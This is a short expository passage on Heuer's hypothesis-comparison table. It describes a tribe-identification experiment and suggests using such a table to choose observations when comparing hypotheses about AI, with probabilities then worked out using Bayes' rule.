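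In the tribe experiment, analysts who filled in the table were much better at seeing which clues distinguished the tribes, though their probabilities were no better. People comparing AI hypotheses need that skill when they choose what to watch for. They could use a table like Heuer's to pick the observations, then work out the probabilities separately with Bayes' rule and check that they add up to 100 percent.
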